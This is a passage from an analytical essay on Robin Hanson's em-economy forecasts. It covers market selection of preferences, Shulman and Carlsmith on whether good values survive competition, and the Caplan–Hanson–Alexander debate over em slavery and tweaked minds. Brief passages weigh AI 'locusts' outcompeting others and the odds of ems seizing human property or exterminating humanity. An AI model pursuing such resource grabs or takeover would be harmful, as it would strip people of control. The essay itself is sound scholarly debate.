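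Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that when investors are equally patient, those who predict accurately prosper most and drive out those who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that in a wide class of markets, discount factors and beliefs entirely determine who survives, so it makes no difference how much an investor fears risk or how quickly she tires of consuming more. Economics offers few clearer statements that severe competition can have little effect on what people want.

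Their theorem has two important conditions. One is that markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on anything that might happen. The 2008 survey includes a counterexample where an asset always doubles in value. One investor knows this, and another always expects it to triple. The optimist saves more because he expects a higher return, and the well-informed investor has no way to bet against him. Ten periods after the two had equal wealth, the well-informed investor has less than 2 percent of the total.

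The theorem also requires that the total available for consumption stay within fixed limits. Hanson's em economy doubles every few weeks, so it fails this condition for as long as the boom lasts. In a growing economy, Blume and Easley explain, survival also depends on how quickly people's desire for more fades as they get richer. Someone who wants the hundredth million nearly as much as the first has more reason to save for a richer future than someone who hardly cares for a second million. If growth is fast enough, the one with the stronger desire for more can take over even if she is less patient or worse informed.

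Growth selects for one feature of final values, which is that they can never be fully satisfied. An em who wants a quiet garden will probably lose ground to one who wants as many cathedrals as possible, but an em who wants as many gardens as possible would do just as well as the cathedral builder.

### How preferences evolve

Some economists and biologists study evolution more directly. They model agents that inherit preferences and act on them, then work out which preferences would spread.

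The simplest result concerns patience. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson repeats an argument associated with the anthropologist Alan Rogers. A child shares only half of a parent's genes, so selection should favor parents who value a benefit to the child a generation from now about half as much as the same benefit to themselves today. With 29 years to a generation, that is a discount of about 2.4 percent a year, which Hanson thinks is a decent approximation of actual rates of return. A copied em passes on everything, so this reason for impatience would disappear. Critics object that people discount the future mostly because they age and may not be able to enjoy their wealth later. That reason should also be weaker for a clan that can restart a saved copy at any age.

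Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson found that when deaths are independent, selection favors a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate. Growth matters because one extra descendant is a larger share of a small population now than of a big one later. If disasters can strike everyone at once, selection favors an even higher rate. In an em economy that doubled every month, one copy today would be worth two copies next month, even if nobody ever died. That is extremely impatient by human standards, but it is consistent with the infinite patience of Hanson's colonists, because the only returns they don't discount are those that keep pace with growth.

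Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked how much selection would make people care about others. In their model, nobody can see anyone else's preferences, but people with the same preferences meet more often than they would by chance. Selection then favors people who maximize

(1 − σ) × own payoff + σ × payoff if the other person acted the same way

where σ measures how strongly like meets like. Only when σ is zero does selection favor pure selfishness. An em who mostly dealt with copies of itself would have a σ close to one. If the model applied, the em would treat its clan almost as Immanuel Kant recommended, by asking what would happen if everyone did the same.

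These results are about values, and they are fairly specific. They give the rate at which an agent should trade the present for the future, or its own gain for someone else's, but they don't specify what the gain consists of beyond its effect on reproduction. Alger and Weibull's theorem also has an explicit exception for rival preferences that lead to the same behavior, because selection cannot remove them.

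### Patient agents with different ends

The researcher Carl Shulman uses this exception to argue against Hanson's colonization story. He imagines two civilizations that begin to spread through an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can. The Locusts seem bound to win, since the Eudaimonians keep pausing their expansion to make people happy.

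Shulman points out that the Eudaimonians can race outward at almost the same speed as the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies they can get to, and only then use their resources for happy lives. Their probes would have to carry instructions to do this, which Shulman guesses would add perhaps a billionth to the enormous store of data that any such probe already needs for navigation and manufacturing. Data is only a small part of a probe's mass, so the probe might travel slower by one part in a trillion. At that speed, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind when the Locusts had gone ten billion light-years.

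The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach. The race therefore ends before such a small handicap can matter, though it would be fatal over an infinite distance. Ordinary bad luck along the way would matter far more. The Eudaimonians might have to burn a lot of resources early on to keep up, but they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached.

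Hanson has accepted much of this. Replying to Shulman, he agreed that colonists who controlled a large part of the early frontier could control a large part of whatever resources remained unburned at the end, if they first competed as aggressively as everyone else. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.

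That answer works better for designed machines than for ems. The members of an em clan that postponed building its cathedral for a thousand subjective years would have human minds, human temptations and many chances to change their plans.

### Values with a running cost

Shulman's argument works because the Eudaimonians can put off nearly all the cost of their values. Selection should gradually remove values that cost something in every period. We can calculate how gradually by comparing an agent that spends a fraction c of its wealth each period on something unproductive with an otherwise identical rival that doesn't. After n periods, the agent's wealth relative to its rival's is (1 − c)^n.

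| Cost per period | Relative wealth after 500 periods | Relative wealth after 5,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | practically nothing |
| 0.1% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 61% |
| One part in a trillion | practically 100% | practically 100% |

How much a costly value declines depends on its cost multiplied by the number of periods. The value barely declines when this product is much less than one, and it has nearly vanished when the product is more than about five. Selection does remove costly values, but a forecaster also has to say how costly they are and how long selection continues without interruption.

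The cost may matter sooner for an em. The investors in the table can grow slowly and still stay in business, but an em has to win a job. If she insists on spending one hour of a twelve-hour workday listening to music, she does about 8 percent less work for the same hardware. Where wages are only 10 percent above the cost of hardware, that takes most of her margin, and her employer may prefer a clan that doesn't care for music. If she can listen while drafting contracts without slowing down, there is no selection pressure against her love of music.

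It therefore matters whether a mind can put off acting on a value. It usually can if the value concerns the distant future, so competition may leave such values alone, but it can't put off a wish about how to spend today. Most of the traits on Hanson's list concern daily life, such as working long hours and being calm about the end of a short-lived copy. Shulman's argument therefore weakens a forecast of those traits less than it weakens a forecast that all minds will end up wanting nothing but descendants.

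In Shulman's race, the Eudaimonians can safely start spending once there are no more galaxies to reach, but an em economy has no such endpoint. Whenever the clan starts building its cathedral, it will fall behind rivals who are still reinvesting everything. If it keeps waiting, it will still love cathedrals but never build one. It could instead spend a little each year, like the investor who keeps 98 percent. It can then last for a long time against rivals who spend nearly as much, but not against rivals who spend nothing.

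### When means become ends

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the long-run future, took up the question in his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*. He supposes that humans have learned how to make AI systems pursue whatever values their owners choose. People could then have AI systems compete on their behalf, even if no human could do the work. He asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage.

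Carlsmith calls Shulman's kind of reply the "strategy-stealing assumption", a name he takes from Paul Christiano. A utilitarian competing with a machine that wants only paperclips can copy everything the machine does until it is time to use the resources. Carlsmith thinks this may well fail against "locusts", which want to consume resources as fast as possible and have no further use for them. A locust that arrives at a new galaxy might burn it all to reach the next one 1 percent faster. The utilitarian and the paperclip maker would both hate to do that, because each wants the galaxy for something.

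He distinguishes this from ordinary wasteful races, where everyone would be better off going slower. The utilitarian and the paperclip maker could agree to save fuel if they could enforce the agreement. They couldn't make a similar deal with a locust, because it wants the waste itself.

Carlsmith also lists less exotic ways to lose. An agent might refuse to lie, steal, or use a strategy that causes a lot of suffering. It might have to protect fragile humans, or spend resources to keep its successors' values from drifting, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want. It might stop to reflect while others rush ahead. These are all disadvantages during the competition, so an agent can't avoid them by promising to do good at the end.

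It is hard to say how much the locusts would win. A commenter on the talk thought it about 80 percent likely that defense in space is easier than attack. In that case, locusts couldn't take over what others had already settled, and the commenter estimated that leaving them entirely unchecked might lose about 20 percent of the future's value. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. His surprise seems fair, since no one has ever observed a war in space.

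In the talk, Carlsmith also has a more general worry that agents may come to value their means for their own sake. He sees steady pressure in this direction, since someone who simply enjoys acquiring resources may compete slightly better than someone who needs a reason. The cathedral clan shows how this might happen. Each generation has to teach the next to save. Members who love cathedrals keep asking when the building will begin, and sometimes persuade the others to spend, while those who love saving never raise the question. Over enough generations, the clan could forget that it was saving to build a cathedral and keep saving anyway.

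I find this argument for Hanson's conclusion more convincing than his own claim about simple, abstract aims, because it needs only a small difference in who gives in to temptation.

 It would still take many generations, and it would go more slowly the more faithfully clans could copy their values.

### When competition produces familiar values

Carlsmith and Hanson mostly ask what competition would wear away, while Beren Millidge, in a keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, asked what it might create. Humans evolved friendship, curiosity and a sense of fairness under harsh competition, and Millidge argues that the competition helped produce these traits. A group that cooperates can usually beat individuals who don't, but it has to deal with cheats. Affection helps people cooperate, and anger makes them punish the cheats.

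He also doubts that competition would leave only one kind of mind. A great many species of plankton coexist, even though they compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specializing against it, so its advantage shrinks as it spreads. An evolutionary equilibrium can therefore be a mixture of types. If minds are like plankton in this respect, forecasters may be wrong to expect a single set of values to win.

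Millidge expects competition to produce kindness only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from trade, and good enough communication to make agreements. They have to meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. Cheating also has to be possible, since many human values exist to prevent it. Finally, agents must have limited computing power, because a rule like "don't steal" is useful to someone who can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them.

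Millidge gives reasons why AI systems might not meet these conditions in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the version of the talk on his website. They might read one another's internal states so well that deceit became impossible. They might merge instead of trading. They might also have enough computing power to calculate the best moment to betray a partner, and so never need a rule against betrayal. Such agents could cooperate for a very long time without valuing cooperation.

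Ems would meet more of the conditions than these machines, at least at first. They have human brains, which engineers cannot merge or read in the baseline scenario, and they already have human rules of thumb. But a leading clan might have much more power than a minor one, and by Millidge's argument it would have little reason to be kind to those who can't help or threaten it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognisable Values*, objected that evolution could have given humans different drives that did the same job. Humans could still have been social, tool-using omnivores, but with instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. This seems right. Competition may require ems to have some motive for working hard and keeping agreements, but many motives would do. The particular ones have to come from the scanned humans, so a forecast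 of em values probably gets most of its content from them too.

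## Would the same competition produce eager professionals, docile slaves or minds without leisure?

If ems get most of their motives from the people engineers scan, a forecaster has to know who those people would be and what employers could do to the ems afterwards. Three writers start from the same competition but reach very different answers. Hanson expects ems to resemble today's top performers: able, sociable and devoted to their work. Bryan Caplan expects most of them to be docile slaves. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, expects employers to alter ems until they can think about nothing but the task.

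Caplan considers ems astronomically unlikely and grants them only for the sake of argument. He and Hanson argued about the book in a dozen blog posts in the summer of 2016. In one of them, Hanson wrote that they both accept that a competitive em world would look for the most productive combination of people to scan, tweaks to make, and ways to train and organize the workers.

### Caplan's docile slaves

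Hanson repeatedly stresses that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on his blog Bet On It, Caplan asked why employers wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who serve their employers without complaint. Such ems would differ little from ordinary AI software, and he wrote on Econlib (2016) that discussing their love lives or religion was silly.

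Hanson's ems, by contrast, have more vivid and memorable personalities than people today and are more defiant of authority when young, according to the book's *Introduction*. Employers copy whole teams, whose members work, socialize and retire together.

Caplan argued in a later post on Bet On It that human empathy evolved to help humans cooperate and extends only weakly to other mammals. He therefore thinks that neither most people nor the courts would see ems as human. He expects people to treat ems about as they treat characters in video games. Whoever made the first ems would then decide which brains to copy, and what conditions the copies woke up in, purely out of self-interest.

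Caplan next argues that self-interest favors slavery. He thinks an owner's only selfish reason not to treat a worker as a slave is that he doesn't know how much the worker can do. Copying removes this problem, because an owner can test a few dozen copies under threat of death and hold all the others to the same standard. Caplan doesn't expect ems to win their freedom later, because kindness would cost more and more as the em economy grew, and workers bred for docility, like farm animals, would be unlikely to organize a revolt. He concludes that a large majority of ems would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". This doesn't trouble him, because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

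In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies to the point about sympathy that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned must either expect others to treat their ems decently or die against their will. He expects these people to be volunteers at the peak of well-paid careers, in a world where slavery is illegal.

That answer is good for the first few ems but weaker for the billionth. Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal, one productive slave could fill a whole slave sector with her copies, so it would hardly matter that most people had refused. The outcome would depend on whether slaves would do the work more cheaply than free ems.

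### Fear as a motive

Hanson had argued in the book that employers in advanced industries almost never inflict pain on their workers, which suggests that pain isn't much use to them. Caplan's simpler explanation is that free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who didn't have that option, feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb in time, and Caplan thinks this fear was a powerful motive.

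In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that, according to research on motivation, threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical labor. Employers who want creativity, careful thought, initiative or persuasion usually have to motivate workers some other way. He also said that the slaves of Stalin and Hitler were not known for high output. He thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and asked who believes torture would make them more productive in the long run.

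Caplan does believe that terror can make people work productively, provided they can't leave. In his rejoinder to Hanson, he pointed out that the research covers only people who are free to quit, so it can't show how well terror works on people who aren't. He also said the labor camps produced little because their purpose was to crush enemies.

He is right about this gap in the research, but his example doesn't fill it. The Soviet scientists worked from a stolen American design, and American scientists who were free to resign had built the first bomb in about three years without a design to copy. Fear evidently didn't stop the Soviet scientists from doing complex work, but it is much harder to tell whether it improved their work.

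Caplan's more original point is that an owner can demand more from slaves when he knows how much they can do. Suppose a mine owner has a hundred slaves and doesn't know how much each can dig. If he sets a quota that only the best ten can meet and kills everyone who misses it, he loses ninety workers, so he has to set an easy quota or offer rewards. An owner with a hundred copies of one lawyer can find out that she drafts ten contracts a week when her life depends on it, and then demand ten from every copy.

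This would work well if all contracts were equally difficult and their quality were obvious. But a frightened lawyer can meet her quota with ten careless contracts, and her owner may not find out until a client sues. The tests measure her ability, but the owner also needs to know how much care she took.

Slavery would also save the owner very little. At the invented prices used earlier, a much-copied lawyer costs $3.50 an hour, of which $3.20 goes to hardware and training. An owner would still have to pay that $3.20, plus the cost of guarding her. Even without guards, a free lawyer would be cheaper if slavery reduced the slave's output by more than about 9 percent.

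A commenter on Hanson's blog argued that if ems earned only 0.1 percent more than subsistence, monitoring that cost 0.1 percent of an em's upkeep would use up the owner's whole gain. The commenter cited a model by the economist Evsey Domar, in which nobody needs slaves when free workers earn barely more than subsistence.

By these calculations, slavery would have the advantage if fear didn't harm the work and guards were cheap. A saving of a few percent would then be enough to put free clans out of business. Low wages make slavery less tempting to any one employer, but they also make small cost differences more decisive.

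### What past slavery shows

Caplan told Hanson to read the literature on the economics of slavery, and Hanson summarized it in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, which owners have combined in different ways. On a galley or a cotton plantation, the owner controlled almost everything and threatened pain to force particular actions. Household slaves and slaves in complex jobs more often decided the details of their work, seldom suffered deliberate pain, and kept some income or status. Other owners let slaves choose where to live and work in return for a fixed payment or a share of their earnings, or let them buy their freedom.

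Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, and therefore badly suited to full control. He grants that full control would probably suit a few jobs in such a large economy. For the rest, he thinks an ordinary debt would give an investor nearly everything slavery could, without damaging the worker's motivation. He also says owners could monitor ems more closely and prevent their escape, which would make slavery easier.

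Hanson's other argument is that slaves have usually been a minority even where slavery was common. He put them at about 10 percent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the US South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the historian Bradley Hansen (2016) corrected several of Hanson's facts, noting that slaves made up at least 25 percent of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57 percent in South Carolina.

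Hanson had also written that white men fathered only 1 to 2 percent of slave babies. Bradley Hansen replied that nobody knows the figure, and that as many as 10 percent of former slaves told African American interviewers their father was white. He also objected to Hanson's treatment of indentured servitude as temporary slavery, a view he had never seen a historian endorse. Hanson had suggested that credit market failures might explain why Southern owners didn't turn their slaves into debtors, but the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves.

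Two of these corrections bear on ems. In South Carolina, slaves outnumbered free people in a commercial economy. The history of Southern credit is an even bigger problem for Hanson, because he lists better credit markets among the reasons slavery declined and expects them to improve further in the em world. He can still rely on the explanation he thought more plausible, that full control was especially productive on plantations.

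Slavery in the American South was also profitable. According to Econlib's account of the research, slaves earned their owners an average return of 8 to 10 percent, about the same as other investments. Competition between investors therefore did nothing to drive slavery out, at least where the work was routine.

The rarity of slavery in the past is weak evidence that em slaves would be rare, because human slaves were expensive to replace. Hanson explains that most slave populations shrank unless a war supplied new captives, since interest rates were too high for owners to profit from raising children. An em's owner could instead copy a trained adult. History is therefore a better guide to which jobs suit slaves than to how many em slaves there would be.

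### How much docility would cost

A slave can still have a strong personality, so Caplan needs a separate reason to expect docility. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on torturing or frightening them. Owners in the past sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason, but an em's owner could copy someone who was already docile.

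In his last reply, *My Caplan Turing Test* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson argued that owners would put docility ahead of every other quality only if slave rebellions were frequent and expensive, in which case free workers would be a better bargain. He added that if owners avoided rebellion by choosing extremely docile people, those workers would be poor at creative tasks, persuading others and taking the initiative, so free workers would again be a better bargain.

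He also looked up docility in personality research, where psychologists treat it as part of passivity. Passivity goes most strongly with neuroticism, and also with agreeableness and a lack of openness to new things. Of these traits, only agreeableness suggests a better worker in most jobs. He found no data on what slave buyers paid for docility, but he did find that a guarantee against running away, which seems fairly close, raised a slave's price in the US South.

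The dilemma is more persuasive against extreme docility than against a moderate amount. Suppose employers hire only from the most docile tenth of humanity, and docility is unrelated to ability. That leaves 800 million people to choose from instead of eight billion. If employers still want the best thousand, and ability follows a bell curve, the cutoff falls from about 5.2 standard deviations above average to about 4.7. These people would still be extraordinarily able, and they might make up for their lower ability by needing less supervision.

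The sacrifice would be larger if docile people tend to be neurotic, as the research suggests, and larger still if owners wanted someone who never disagrees with anybody, since few such people may exist. Hanson can fairly say that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like. This makes Caplan's more extreme descriptions hard to believe, but it doesn't rule out owners searching for exceptions.

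### The five-page audit

Hanson thought critics were judging the book by a handful of predictions they disliked. In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, he proposed a broader test, asking Caplan to imagine a large sample of tenured social scientists deriving as many consequences of cheap ems as they could from simple, widely accepted theories. He asked where Caplan would rank him among them for accuracy and for the number of forecasts.

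Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that Hanson would rank at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for quantity. He thought Hanson's entire analysis depended on which people employers emulate, and that no standard theory settles this. If employers copied robot-like people and enslaved them, he thought at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong.

This surprised Hanson, who couldn't see what docility had to do with most of his forecasts. For instance, docility shouldn't affect the delays in a virtual meeting or the saving from training one em and copying it many times. He challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

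Caplan used a random number generator to choose pages from three of the book's six parts, those on economics, organization and sociology. It selected pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336. In *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, he quoted 23 passages from those pages and responded to each.

In response to Hanson's discussion of growth on page 189, Caplan agreed that productive firms could displace their rivals faster by copying whole teams, but he doubted that most innovation would still come from many small improvements if the innovators were nearly all alike. On page 216, Hanson predicts huge cities, partly because ems can hold virtual meetings without traveling. Caplan replied that telecommuting has had little effect on cities so far, and that virtual beings have less reason to live near each other.

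Caplan rejected much of what Hanson says on page 241 about clans and mass labor markets, because robot-like ems would belong to their owners' teams and wouldn't form clans. On page 304, Hanson suggests that ems, who can't pretend to be physically sick, might use temporary mental illness as an excuse to avoid social obligations. Caplan replied that robot-like ems wouldn't make excuses for anything. He agreed with Hanson's claim on page 336 that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems, but he disagreed that the human share of wealth would shrink, because he thought ems would own nothing.

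Caplan's overall verdict was that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". He added that Hanson's reasoning sometimes looked shaky even on his own premises.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson counted again. He set aside one passage that Caplan had declined to judge, one in which Caplan had objected only to the use of a word, and two that he thought Caplan had misread. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted seven and rejected twelve, or 63 percent. Hanson attributed six of the twelve rejections to the idea that ems would be robot-like, and estimated that without it Caplan would have rejected only 31 percent.

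Both men's figures depend on how they count. Three of the seven acceptances are weak, reading only "Very vague, but ok". To get 31 percent, Hanson also has to assume that Caplan would have accepted the other six passages if he hadn't expected docile ems, but Caplan might have had other objections to them. Two more rejections depend on the related premise that humans would own all ems and all wealth.

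| Way of counting | Rejected | Passages counted | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's recount | 12 | 19 | 63% |
| Without the three "very vague" acceptances | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Docility rejections become acceptances | 6 | 19 | 32% |
| Docility rejections left out | 6 | 13 | 46% |
| Docility and ownership rejections become acceptances | 4 | 19 | 21% |

The sample is also small. Even if Caplan's 19 judgments were independent, they would be compatible with him rejecting between about 41 and 81 percent of similar passages. The exercise also measures how often Caplan disagreed with Hanson, not how often Hanson was wrong.

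In the audit, all six of Caplan's rejections that Hanson traced to docility come from pages 241 and 304, which deal with how ems feel about their lives, their clans and themselves. The only passage Caplan accepted on page 304 was about brand loyalty. Hanson traced none of the disagreements about growth or cities to docility. So he is probably right that much of his economics would still hold if different people were copied, but Caplan seems right that the psychology would not.

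Hanson ended by asking for evidence. Caplan had cited no research, while Hanson had used dozens of articles on what makes workers productive. Whatever the quality of those articles, none favored robot-like workers or tortured slaves.

### Alexander's minds without leisure

In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander starts from the tweaks that Hanson already allows, and his argument doesn't require slavery or unusually docile people. A psychiatrist who prescribes a drug has to worry about its effects on the rest of the patient's brain and body, but engineers could apply the equivalent of the drug to only one small region of an em's brain. They could also test it on thousands of copies and reload a saved version of any copy they damaged. Alexander therefore expects tweaks to become much more powerful than today's drugs.

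Hanson suggests that ems might suppress their sexual desire, perhaps with an on-off switch, because sex takes time and attention. Alexander points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and expects it to happen almost as soon as the first ems arrive. He also considers stimulants such as Adderall and modafinil, which help people concentrate. Their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health, which matter little for a worker with a saved copy and no body. Employers would therefore have no reason not to give the drugs to every em all the time, and could raise the dose if, for example, a lawyer started thinking about philosophy while working on a contract.

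Alexander last considers control over reward. Surgeons can already stimulate the brain's reward centers, which is called wireheading, but for an em this would take a line of code instead of an operation. Ems who controlled their own reward would not need leisure. If their bosses controlled it, the bosses could make a worker want only to continue the task. Hanson expects little slavery in the em world, partly because slaves work less well than free people. Alexander thinks a worker controlled this way would be worse off than a slave, and Hanson's point about poor motivation wouldn't apply to her.

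Moral objections wouldn't prevent any of this in a lightly regulated economy. If a tweak horrified 99 percent of people, employers could copy the 1 percent who accepted it.

Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of fully tweaked ems and an "Ascended Economy", an idea he takes from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its CEO wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to soccer practice. Algorithms and robots replace the inventor, the staff and the CEO, and later the batteries power trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies instead of parents' cars. Every replacement is profitable, but by the end nobody is left who wants anything the economy produces.

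Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, that Alexander underestimates how useful human habits are. Breaks make people more productive, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind neglects the current task but may notice a hidden problem or opportunity. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and play office politics, and love and sex can help maintain relationships. Since these habits once helped our ancestors compete, he expects employers to adapt them rather than remove them.

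Hanson's example is Alexander himself, who has a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and also writes long, careful essays. Hanson doubts that Alexander would produce more overall if drugs made him forget about sex and stop daydreaming, and thinks an em economy would want many copies of him much as he is.

The point about wandering minds is the strongest of these. A lawyer who can't take her mind off the next clause may miss that the contract conflicts with a new law. The point about breaks is weaker, because an employer can let one em rest and then make a thousand copies of it, so the benefit of rest doesn't require most working ems to have any free time. The point about office politics is weaker still. Politics helps one worker get promoted ahead of another, but an employer might prefer a team in which nobody bothered with it.

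A tweak could spread even if its gains were small. On the earlier figures for hour-long tasks, ending fatigue would increase output by about 6 percent, more than half of a 10 percent margin over hardware costs. A commenter on Hanson's reply imagined a modified em that did the same work with 10 percent less computing power. If its inventors took 5 percent of its wages as a royalty, employers would still prefer it, and the inventors would earn 5 percent of the wages in a whole industry. Many people would look for tweaks that could earn them that much.

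Hanson doesn't deny that this might happen eventually. He claims only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive in the early em era. His forecast could therefore be right about the early ems and Alexander's about their successors, depending on how quickly engineers learned to improve on the brain.

### What competition leaves open

The lawyer example shows how all three writers can accept the same competition yet predict different minds. Suppose a free, sociable lawyer costs $3.50 an hour and a docile slave costs $3.20 plus 10 cents for a guard. A lawyer whose employer has tweaked her to think only about the task also costs $3.50. For each worker, the table gives the cost of the work the free lawyer does in an hour, under three invented assumptions about what makes people productive.

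| Assumption | Free professional | Docile slave | Tweaked worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery and narrowed attention each reduce output by 15% | **$3.50** | $3.88 | $4.12 |
| Slavery does no harm, and narrowed attention reduces output by 15% | $3.50 | **$3.30** | $4.12 |
| Slavery reduces output by 15%, and narrowed attention raises it by 15% | $3.50 | $3.88 | **$3.04** |

In every row, employers copy the cheapest lawyer and competition is equally severe. The winner changes from Hanson's professional to Caplan's slave to Alexander's tweaked worker because the assumed effects on output differ, and those assumptions have to come from psychology. "The most productive mind wins" is compatible with all three rows, so we can't use it to predict a mind's character without a theory of what makes minds productive.

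The answer may also differ between jobs. Narrowed attention might help an em draft a standard lease but make it worse at handling a complicated merger. Sociable professionals could then work alongside ems who think only about leases, and a forecast of the typical em would depend on how much of each kind of work there was.

The forecast also depends on who owns the ems. Hanson's prediction that ems would be calm about the ending of short-lived copies assumes that employers need the worker's consent. An owner who didn't need consent could run short-lived copies of a worker who dreaded being ended. The owner would probably still prefer a calm worker, but could choose a terrified one who was more capable.

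Owners might want docility for reasons unrelated to output. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the risk would add up to about 40 percent in a single human year, because ems live so much faster than humans. After a public debate with Hanson in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30 percent. Hanson replied in a comment that he had meant 30 percent at most. Even if the risk were much lower, human owners would have good reason to pay extra for obedient ems, including ones who were worse at work such as drafting contracts.

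## Do findings about today's people hold for such different minds?

Hanson's best answer to Caplan was that he had used dozens of studies and Caplan had cited none. But those studies describe people who have one body, live one life and have never met a copy of themselves. All our evidence about human societies comes from the past, as Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* points out, so every forecaster has to rely on it. The hard part is telling which findings would still be true of an em.

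### Jones's objection

The physicist Richard Jones criticized nearly everything in the book except its physics. In excerpts that Hanson quotes in *Age of Em Criticism*, Jones doubts that we understand human nature and societies well enough to predict the character of "post-human" ones. He notes that Hanson often can't make a firm prediction, which he finds commendably even-handed but damaging to the larger claim. He also asks how anyone knows what foragers valued, since very few forager societies survived into historical times and what we know of their values comes from anthropologists and ethnographers who had their own biases.

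Hanson replied that he would rather rely on the experts in each field than on Jones's generic skepticism. Economists think economics applies to past and distant societies with different technology, and anthropologists think they can understand the cultures they visit. According to Hanson's *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, Jones then complained on Twitter that Hanson preferred to argue from authority.

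The economics in at least the early steps of Hanson's argument is well supported. When the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, labor became scarce and real wages eventually rose, although few of the people involved could have explained why. It is reasonable to expect that a glut of workers would likewise lower wages in an em city. But an economist can explain medieval wages without knowing whether the laborers were neurotic or got up early, so this success gives little support to forecasts about em personality.

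His answer about foragers doesn't resolve the problem. An anthropologist may understand a living foraging band very well and still not know what people valued twenty thousand years ago. The bands that survived long enough to be studied often lived on land that farmers didn't want, and many traded with farmers, so they may not be typical of their ancestors.

This weakens the forecast less than it might seem to, because surveys of living people show directly that poor and rich countries have different values. Hanson needs the foragers only to explain why. Without that explanation, though, he has no particular reason to think that a poor em would fit the pattern found among modern countries.

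A commentary in Washington Monthly takes a middle position between the two men. It recommends that social scientists look for the forces that limit the range of possible futures rather than make predictions as specific as Hanson's. By that standard, they could reasonably forecast low wages but not early rising.

Jones's doubt applies equally to every prediction in the book, so a reader can't use it to choose between them. It is more useful to look at particular ways a finding about humans could fail for ems.

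### Marriage and pay

Married men today earn more, on average, than single men of similar age and education. Hanson predicts that ems will more often be married, because productive people today more often are. Whether this follows depends on why married men earn more.

The qualities that make someone a good worker may also make him a good husband. If so, Hanson's inference works, because an employer who copies the best workers will get people who are inclined to marry, even if marriage itself adds nothing to their output.

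Marriage might instead raise output. If it does so because a spouse takes over some of the cooking and cleaning, the benefit disappears for ems, who never need to cook or clean. If it does so by making people steadier, the benefit might remain.

Or employers may favor married men, perhaps because they think a man with a family needs the promotion more. Marriage would then correlate with pay but not with output. An employer who could run a thousand trial copies of each candidate would see their output directly and have no reason to care who was married.

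Hanson needs marriage only to correlate with productivity, not to cause it, but his sources must have measured productivity itself and not whatever bosses happen to reward. Even then, an em copied from a married woman inherits only her disposition to marry, and her husband may not be among the thousand people worth copying.

### Conscientiousness at the extreme

Conscientious people tend to do better in most jobs, and this is probably the least controversial item in the personality profile. But the evidence comes from ordinary workers. If productivity follows a bell curve, a survey of a thousand people will include about 23 who are more than two standard deviations above average and one or two who are more than three. Each of Hanson's thousand originals is more than five standard deviations above average, so he has to assume that the relationship between conscientiousness and productivity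 continues far beyond the range surveyed.

If researchers could study the top thousand, they would probably find almost no relation between conscientiousness and productivity within the group. This need not count against Hanson's view, because the members differ so little in productivity that even a real relation would be hard to see. Statisticians call this range restriction. Similarly, height may seem to matter little among professional basketball players, although nearly all of them are tall.

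A bigger concern is that the relation between conscientiousness and productivity might change at high levels of productivity. Conscientiousness might make a poor lawyer good, while becoming extraordinary depends on memory or imagination. In the earlier example, if a correlation of 0.2 held at every level, about 86 percent of the chosen thousand would be above the human average. If the relation levels off two standard deviations above average productivity, the figure falls to about 66 percent. The relation could also reverse near the top if very conscientious people waste time checking work that is already correct, and nobody has the data to rule this out.

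### Early rising and the Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned against using past statistical patterns to predict the effects of a new policy, because those patterns can depend on the old policy. In the best-known example, high inflation had tended to go with low unemployment, so it looked as if a government could create jobs by letting prices rise. But the pattern had existed while workers and employers expected fairly stable prices. Once they came to expect inflation, they built it into wages, and the extra jobs disappeared.

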